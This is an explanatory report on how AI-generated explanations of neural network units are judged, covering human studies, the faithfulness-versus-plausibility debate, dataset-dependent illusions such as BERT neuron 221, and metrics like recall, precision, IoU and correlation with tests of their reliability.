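# Judging the Explanations AI Models Write of Neural Network Internals: Human Ratings and Automated Tests

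## What models write about network internals, and why it is hard to check

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) through a long chain of arithmetic. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts well. Developers can read every one of these numbers but can explain very few of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of such a network do. For years, researchers did this by choosing a part, reading text on which it responded strongly, and writing down a guess. Since about 2023, language models have also been writing these guesses, in enormous numbers. Each guess is usually a sentence or a paragraph of ordinary English about one part of a network, and someone has to decide whether it is true.

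In this report, a *unit* is any part of a network that gets its own explanation. Its *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, it produces on a given input. The *explainer* is the model that writes the explanation. The *scorer* is the model or person that applies the explanation to examples, so that someone can grade it.

### What gets explained

The oldest target is the neuron, which produces a single number for each token the network reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. One explanation was "days of the week", which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested on new sentences in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in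 a sentence about groceries. It also fired on text that names no day, in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Neurons turned out to be awkward things to describe, because most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers have moved to a different unit for that reason. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the first network's activations out of a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, the rebuilt activation is

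$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the true activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{W}_i$ is one of the $F$ directions, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that direction on this input. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. An *SAE feature* is one of these directions, active on few inputs. In Claude 3 Sonnet an average of fewer than 300 were active on any one token, out of a stock of a million or more.

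*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. One feature was active in snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context."

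At each token's position, an attention head gives weights to the earlier positions and carries over information from those with high weights. Researchers often explain a head as part of a *circuit*, the subset of a network's components that carry out one task. A much-studied task uses sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary". In the small version of GPT-2, the published circuit for this task has 18 heads. One of them, head 9 in layer 9 (head 9.9), attends to the recipient's name and copies it forward. The people who found the circuit called it a "name mover head". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the same head to Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote that it "identifies and promotes human names as recipients of actions" by attending to whichever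 person in the sentence is not acting.

The newest explanations describe a model's whole activation, the full list of numbers at one layer and one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The explanation, several paragraphs long, described a playful verse about an animal and repeatedly predicted that the next line would end in "rabbit", which it did. The explanations for this poem also quoted an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt.

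### Three ways to produce an explanation

Most explanations so far come from a single pass over examples. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of text through the network and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives an example with three excerpts in which the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The obvious explanation is that the feature responds to idioms. The explainer cannot find out whether it responds to other idioms, or to these phrases when someone means them literally, because it sees only the excerpts selected for it. When Paulo and colleagues selected only the strongest examples,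 they got crisp descriptions that missed much of the feature's range. When they sampled evenly across all strengths, some descriptions became too vague to mean much.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that proposes several hypotheses about a component, designs experiments to distinguish between them, reads the results and repeats until it settles on an answer. While studying head 9.9, it wrote new test sentences, including one about a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether the head worked for anything besides people.

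The couplet explanation came from a third procedure, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to describe activations in words. This explainer receives the activation itself rather than examples. The activation is inserted into the prompt where a word would normally go, and training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct it.

### How many there are

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. Reading them at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about two and a half years. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly when GPT-4 used them to predict activations. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons with explanations that scored 0.8 or better.

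SAEs greatly increased the number of explanations to check. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65 percent of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so a checker could skip those. Checking the rest at a minute each would still take one person nearly a century of full-time work. These SAEs covered only one layer of one model. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released SAEs and related tools for its entire Gemma 3 family, which includes models of up to 27 billion parameters.

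Writing explanations with models has become much cheaper, but the cost of having people read them has not fallen at anything like the same rate. In July 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million interpretations at $200. In EleutherAI's comparison of explainers, the models covered 350 features and the one human labeller covered 35.

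The accuracy of these texts has practical consequences in 2026. Anthropic's researchers used explanations of whole activations to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and found signs in those explanations of reasoning that the models had not written down.

### Why checking is hard

A grader cannot look up the correct description of a neuron, because training produced the neuron and no designer specified what it was for. A short correct description may not exist. OpenAI warned that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. A bad explanation therefore doesn't show whether the explainer missed a simple pattern or there was none to find.

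Two good explanations can also look different. "Name mover head" and Claude's sentence about human recipients describe much the same behaviour, but the first describes what the head copies and the second uses grammar and social roles. A grader who required matching words would fail one of them. But small differences in wording can be errors. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Someone reading quickly could accept "the word *stop*", which is too broad because it covers a lot of text where the feature is inactive, or "*stop* after *don't*", which is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

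Explanations are also hard to check because English can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003, since people use "between" both ways depending on context. A grader has to decide what the explanation means before testing it, and two graders who decide differently will test different things.

Strength of activation raises a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because nearly all of its strongest activations were references to the bridge. Its weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that such names give "a false sense of security". These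 observations can both be true, since the name fits the strongest activations and may fit the rest badly. Whether it counts as correct depends on how much of the range the reader thought it covered.

Finally, the same explainer gives different answers from one run to the next. Haklay and colleagues ran their analysis of each component three times and sorted the results into groups five times per run, and the scores still varied substantially. The explainer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained picks its words partly at random, so it writes a new text each time it is given the same activation. In one experiment, they combined five explanations of a single activation. A grade for a single text may therefore be weak evidence about the method that produced it.

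### Inputs, outputs and roles

Even when the wording is settled, it is often unclear what an explanation is about. "Days of the week" is most naturally read as a claim about *inputs*, that the neuron is active on text that mentions a day. Huang and colleagues state a strict version of this claim, that the neuron activates on all strings that fit the description and no others. The strict version is false if the neuron misses a "Thursday" or fires on "Philadelphia".

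A claim about *outputs* describes how a unit affects the text the model goes on to produce. Knowing which inputs activate the unit does not settle this. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Some units are hard to describe except by their outputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, though no simple description fits the text that activates it. EleutherAI found a similar feature in the model Pythia. The explainer described the activating tokens only as "various function words and punctuation marks", but when it was shown the tokens that the feature makes more likely, they were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants.

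Huang and colleagues borrow a distinction between information that a network *encodes* and information that it *uses*. A neuron could be active on every mention of a year without affecting any answer about years. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by editing that neuron needs a correct claim about how it affects outputs, and a claim about which inputs activate it will not help, however accurate it is.

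A claim about a unit's *role* describes what the unit does in a task and how it works with other components. "Name mover" is one example. In the published account, head 9.9 copies the right name partly because earlier heads steer its attention away from the name that appears twice. Testing this claim requires examining several components together.

A head's role also depends on the task. Haklay and colleagues collected the published circuits for several tasks, and head 9.9 of the small GPT-2 appears in two of them. In the second task, the model completes acronyms, supplying the last letter for "Chief Executive Officer". The researchers who analysed this task called the head a "letter mover" because it copies the capital letter of the corresponding word. The two labels are compatible, but the second is hard to reconcile with Claude's further claim that the head is "specialized for human names"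 and inactive for anything else. That claim may well hold for the sentences the agent tried, but it looks wrong as a general statement about the head. A grader who had only the Mary-and-John task to go on would have had little reason to doubt it.

Explanations of whole activations fit this scheme less neatly, because they describe one moment in one text rather than how a component behaves across texts. Still, the couplet explanation makes more than one kind of claim. One is that the activation carries information about rabbits. Another is that the model will use this information to choose its rhyme, which is a claim about outputs and needs separate evidence.

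### Faithful and plausible

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what the network does, and its *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Huang and colleagues worry in particular about explanations that are incorrect but "intuitive and appealing", because those are the ones people will act on. Language models are very good at writing fluent, reasonable-sounding prose about almost anything, even when they are wrong.

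Claude's explanation of head 9.9 lists experimental findings and then remarks that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", because human social interactions follow predictable reciprocal patterns. The remark reads well enough, but GPT-2 did not evolve, and attention weights and tests on rewritten sentences could not have shown anything about why the head came to work as it does. Conversely, a faithful explanation can look wrong to a human grader. If a neuron responds to three unrelated kinds of text, the faithful explanation lists all three, and most people who saw that list would suspect that the explainer had made a mistake.

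## Why human judgment is the standard, and what it can certify

Researchers often treat human judgment as the gold standard, as Haklay and colleagues observe. The main reason is that people have to understand explanations and act on them. A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful description of it, but almost nobody could use the list to predict what the network will do, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Human judgment is still fallible, since people can find a false explanation convincing or a true one suspicious.

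In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They argue that people want explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so no set of tests can establish that it is safe. An explanation may let a person notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. If this is the purpose of explanations, then any automatic score for them is a stand-in for human understanding, and there is little reason to trust the score until someone has compared it with what people understand. A formula that rewards short explanations, for instance, is only worth using if people understand shorter ones better.

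Researchers appeal to human judgment as a standard far more often than they apply it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers that used keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 128, or 0.7 percent, reported a human study. That figure probably overstates the neglect, since a paper can use these keywords without claiming to help people understand anything better.

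### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real job. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter measures whether doctors diagnose better with it. As a baseline, they also want to know how much explanations written by people would have helped. For descriptions of network internals, an experimenter could give auditors a model with a hidden fault and compare how many find it with and without the descriptions. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but it takes experts' time and careful design.

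A *human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the job but keeps its essence, so that lay people can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation), or work out how an input would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). For a neuron with the explanation "days of the week", a participant could predict which of two sentences activates it more.

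Lay participants cost less than doctors, but testing every unit in a network is still expensive because there are so many. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small image-recognition network, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would cost about $1.1 million.

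A *functionally-grounded* evaluation replaces people with a formal measure, such as the length of an explanation or a score that a language model computes. These evaluations are cheap and need no ethics approval, but the main difficulty is choosing the measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of explanation that people have already validated, but also allow them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

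Results at one level may not carry over to another. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above some percentage. The AI explained its judgments either by showing similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred the similar plates and trusted them more. People who had to make the decision themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. An experimenter who ran only the simplified prediction task would have been wrong about which explanations people prefer when they make the decision themselves.

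### The objection from faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, raise a more basic objection to human judgment. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Someone who rates the explanation of a neuron sees an English sentence, perhaps with some examples, and reports whether the sentence sounds right, without seeing what the neuron computes. Hiring better raters doesn't help, since nobody has the correct answers to train them on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such ratings measure plausibility and should not be used to evaluate faithfulness.

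They are also wary of using labels that say what a model *should* have answered. A good explanation of a mistaken output has to describe the mistake, and graders who know the right answer may prefer an explanation in which the model reasons sensibly. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

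Jacovi and Goldberg extend the objection to some tests of usefulness. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with this system because the strange-looking highlights help them spot errors, but the highlights don't show which words the system relied on.

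The argument seems right about inspection. The researchers who described the name mover heads did come to understand part of a network, but their evidence came from experiments on the network rather than from how good the description sounded to them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only approach it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

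### Rating an explanation and using it

The objection is much weaker when people use an explanation to predict what the network will do, because their predictions are checked against its recorded behaviour, whereas a rating rests on the rater's own judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this, since they list forward simulation by people among the ways to measure how well an explanation matches a model's decisions.

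However, the random highlights would help people predict the model's outputs on the highlighted texts, because the punctuation marks reveal the errors, but would be useless on new texts without highlights. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones explained. They also measured people's accuracy before and after seeing the explanations, and included as many wrong outputs as right ones so that people could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

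Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates predicting the outputs of two small classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records. Most of the five explanation methods did not clearly improve the students' predictions. The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to whether the students then predicted correctly. On the film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. They caution that this doesn't prove there is no relationship, and the interval is consistent with a modest one.

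Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Most raters would probably approve of this explanation, which is coherent and factually correct. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said no. Across yes-or-no questions, people's inferences from explanations matched the model's answers about 80 percent of the time, which Chen and colleagues consider low. The match did not correlate with how plausible the explanations were. To check the test, they made a model justify the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly. The match fell from 83.4 percent to 38.2 percent, so the test can distinguish bad explanations from better ones.

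The approach those experiments used for a model's answers also works for its units. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new images activated it more. When the new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, people were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the strongly activating image came from around the 99th percentile, even though that is still a very strong activation. People had learned what activated the unit most strongly but little about the rest of its range. These explanations were images, but a sentence written from the same images would probably have the same weakness.

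In an earlier experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two versions of an image, each with a different patch covered, and asked which version activated a unit more. People who saw synthetic images designed to reveal what drives the unit were right 67 percent of the time, but people who saw no explanation were still right 60 percent of the time. Language models used in place of people can also do well without explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave models only a task description and the names of the classes, and on several datasets the models still matched more than 70 percent of a classifier's outputs. Without a no-explanation baseline, an experimenter would credit the explanations with this success.

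Correct predictions don't establish that an explanation describes the right mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers who infer faithfulness from matching outputs have to assume that two models which make the same predictions also reason the same way. But two networks can presumably reach the same answer by different methods, as two students can.

### The BERT illusion

Prediction tests also depend on where the test inputs come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of a neuron. They then looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most.

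The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Anyone checking the explanation "questions about song meanings" against these sentences would have approved it. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events, such as the Battle of Britain Day on 15 September 1940. In novels, they were about characters producing a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

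Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real features of the sentences. However, both also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that there is no reason to think represent a concept. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a unit to represent that pattern. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

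Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The annotators were partly responsible too. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some of the patterns were imagined.

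They did find some neurons with a more stable meaning, where certain words became steadily more or less common along the neuron's range in all four datasets. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. The study is small and mostly covers the last layer of one old model, so its percentages may not apply to SAE features, which researchers train to respond to fewer kinds of text. The advice to use several datasets applies much more widely. A test that drew its new sentences from Quora would probably have passed the song explanation, even if people had used the explanation to make real predictions.

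### What people can certify

People are more reliable when they judge the text in front of them. Huang and colleagues had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each neuron's explanation. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had the model judge whether the activating words fit the explanation. They checked the resulting test sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid. Most people can tell whether a sentence mentions a day of the week, but it is harder to tell whether a sentence fits a vague explanation.

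People can struggle to identify causal role by reading, even when everything is in plain English. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from the step-by-step reasoning that two models wrote for simple maths problems, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. In one problem, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Deleting a filler phrase may change what a model writes next without changing its reasoning in any deep way. Still, people could not see the influence by reading, and they have even less to read in a neuron's activations.

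Completeness is hard to inspect because the cases an explanation misses are often missing from the examples too. When Huang and colleagues tested highly scored explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on new sentences, about half of the text that activated the neurons fell outside the explanations.

| Property | Can people certify it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Yes | Readers report what they understand, or apply the explanation to a new case. |
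| Usefulness | Yes, by doing the task | Compare performance with and without the explanation. Preference and trust can point the wrong way, as Buçinca and colleagues found. |
| Presence of a concept in an example | Usually | The explanation has to be specific enough for readers to agree on what counts. |
| Causal role | Not by inspection | Someone has to change the activation and observe the output. People did barely better than chance in the test by Levy and colleagues, which used written reasoning. |
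| Completeness | Not by inspection | Someone has to search for activating inputs that the explanation leaves out, in several datasets and at several strengths of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found new patterns when they changed the dataset. |

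## Choosing a measure: what a correct explanation must predict

Suppose a neuron is explained as responding to texts that mention a day of the week. People can usually tell whether a text mentions one without knowing what the neuron computes. Comparing their judgments with the neuron's recorded activations over thousands of inputs shows how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activity. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that almost all existing ways of grading explanations are comparisons of this kind. They fit 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval, and then ask which formulas for the comparison can be trusted.

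### Two lists of numbers

In NeuronEval, an explanation is meant to approximate, in terms people can understand, the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. The evaluator chooses $n$ inputs and records the activation on each one to get the *activation vector* $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each entry of the *concept vector* $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ is 1 if the explanation's concept is present in that input and 0 if it is not, or a fraction if, say, two out of three raters said it was present. The explanation's score is a function $s(a, c)$, and a higher score means a better match.

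Four choices define an evaluation:

- The *metric* is the formula that turns the two vectors into a score.
- The *source of concept labels* can be a dataset that people have already labelled, paid raters, or a language model. It can also be a generator that makes new inputs on request, in which case the request doubles as the label.
- The *granularity* is the size of the piece that gets its own entry, such as a whole image, a pixel, a sentence or a token. If each entry covers a sentence, a neuron that fires on "Wednesday" looks the same as one that fires on the word after it.
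- The *probing dataset* is the set of inputs. It should not overlap with the examples that the explainer saw, because an explanation can fit those examples and fail elsewhere.

Published evaluations differ in all four, so their scores are not comparable. Bills and colleagues used correlation on single tokens, with labels from a language model. Other researchers have used labelled pixels or crowd ratings of whole images, with different metrics.

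### The metrics

Several metrics need yes-or-no values, so the evaluator picks a threshold and counts the unit as active on, for example, the top 5 percent of inputs. Each input then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Concept absent | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The explanation plays the part of the prediction here, and the unit's activation is the truth. Writing TP, FP and FN for the number of inputs in each group,

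$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

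Pearson correlation needs no threshold, because it uses the activations at their full strength:

$$\rho(a,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each vector. It is 1 if the activations rise and fall exactly in step with the concept, and around 0 if they have no linear relationship.

### The pet neuron

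Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary neuron and six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on pets, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for "cat", the same as the neuron's vector for "pet", and all ones for "animal".

For "dog" there are two true positives and one false negative, the cat. Recall is therefore 2/3, and precision is 2/2. For "animal" there are three true positives and three false positives, so recall is 3/3 and precision is 3/6. Doing the same for every explanation gives:

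| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet", the right answer, and "animal", which is far too broad, so an evaluator who used recall alone could not tell them apart. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so choosing a narrow explanation is a safe way for an explainer to score well. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on IoU, F1 or correlation.

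The table also shows how much the scores depend on the probing dataset. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because every image contains one, so the label never varies. If the evaluator added thirty photographs of furniture, "animal" would have a correlation of about 0.67. If the evaluator added thirty photographs of wild animals instead, the IoU for "animal" would fall from 0.50 to 0.08.

### Why ratings of the top examples measure recall

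Most human studies of explanations show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit of an image-recognition network, cropped to the region that drove the activation. Workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. The researchers counted a unit as having a clear meaning if more than 75 percent of its images fit the theme. Around 60 percent of units in each layer met this threshold.

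To see what this measures, let $b_i = 1$ if input $i$ is among the images on display and 0 if it is not. Let $c_i = 1$ if the raters agree that the theme is present. The share of images that fit is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The numerator counts the inputs on which the unit is strongly active and the concept is present, which are the true positives. The denominator counts all inputs on which the unit is strongly active, so it is TP + FN. The score is therefore TP/(TP + FN), which is recall. Every input that the raters did not see has $b_i = 0$ and drops out of both sums, so its label cannot affect the score. These unseen inputs include all the false positives, because a false positive is by definition an input on which the unit is inactive. "Animal" would therefore get full marks for the pet neuron, and so would "a picture of something".

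This proof covers studies that ask a yes-or-no question about each input. Many studies instead ask how well a description matches the whole group of inputs, which Oikarinen and colleagues regard as a less precise version of the same question. That may be slightly unfair to the raters, because someone who sees nine photographs of dogs and cats might well mark down "animal" for being vague. But they couldn't tell from the photographs whether the neuron also responds to bears.

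Zhou and colleagues called their measure "precision" because they treated the unit as a detector for the concept, rather than the explanation as a prediction about the unit. Swapping these roles swaps false positives with false negatives, and precision with recall. Both conventions are still used, so readers need to check which one a paper follows before comparing numbers.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real counterpart to the pet neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which makes the unit a butterfly detector by the 75 percent rule. But the dataset had 1,241 Monarch images that AlexNet classified correctly. The other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than the top 60 did, and 72 of those didn't activate it at all.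 In the terms above, "Monarch butterfly" has a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 5 percent.

Lowering the threshold reverses these results. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which the unit best separated Monarchs from everything else. At that threshold, the unit was active on at least 82 percent of the Monarch images, but more than 99 percent of the images that activated it showed something else. The same explanation of the same unit now has high precision and recall below 1 percent, so both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

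### Two tests for a metric

The pet example suggests a general way to check metrics. A correct explanation should score higher than one that covers only part of the right inputs, and higher than one that covers many wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, which work as follows:

1. Take a unit with a known concept and a yes-or-no label for every input, and compute its score.
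2. Damage the labels. In the *Missing Labels Test*, change each positive label to 0 with probability one half. In the *Extra Labels Test*, change randomly chosen negative labels to 1, so that the number of positives doubles on average.
3. Compute the score again with the same activations.
4. Count a success if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for many units and report the percentage of successes.

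For the pet neuron, the Extra Labels Test changes all three negative labels to positive, which gives exactly the labels for "animal". The Missing Labels Test can produce the labels for "dog" or "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics in eight settings, covering image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2. They also ran them on simulated units whose activations matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in every case, after averaging over settings. Some of the metrics need a short definition:

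- *Cosine similarity* is like correlation, but without subtracting the means.
- *AUC* is the chance that a random activating input has a higher concept value than a random non-activating one. *Inverse AUC* is the chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than an input without it.
- *AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off on the concept value changes.
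- *Mean activation difference* is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on the rest.

The results on real units, in percent, include:

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
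| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |

No other metric clearly passed, though two were borderline. The 45.7 percent for precision is about what chance would give. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it falls slightly for about half the units and rises for the rest.

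### Rare concepts

Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active and concepts rarely appear. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly and is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. Doubling the positive labels adds false positives on another fraction $\gamma$. Precision and IoU then fall from 1 to 1/2, and F1 falls to 2/3, whatever $\gamma$ is. But accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the explanation agree, falls only from 1 to $1-\gamma$. For the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the average $\gamma$ is below 0.0003. Explanations twice as broad as they should be would therefore lose less than 0.0003 in accuracy on average, because almost all of the score comes from inputs where the unit is inactive and the explanation predicts that it is. AUC fails for much the same reason. On units that are active on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall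 passes the Extra Labels Test.

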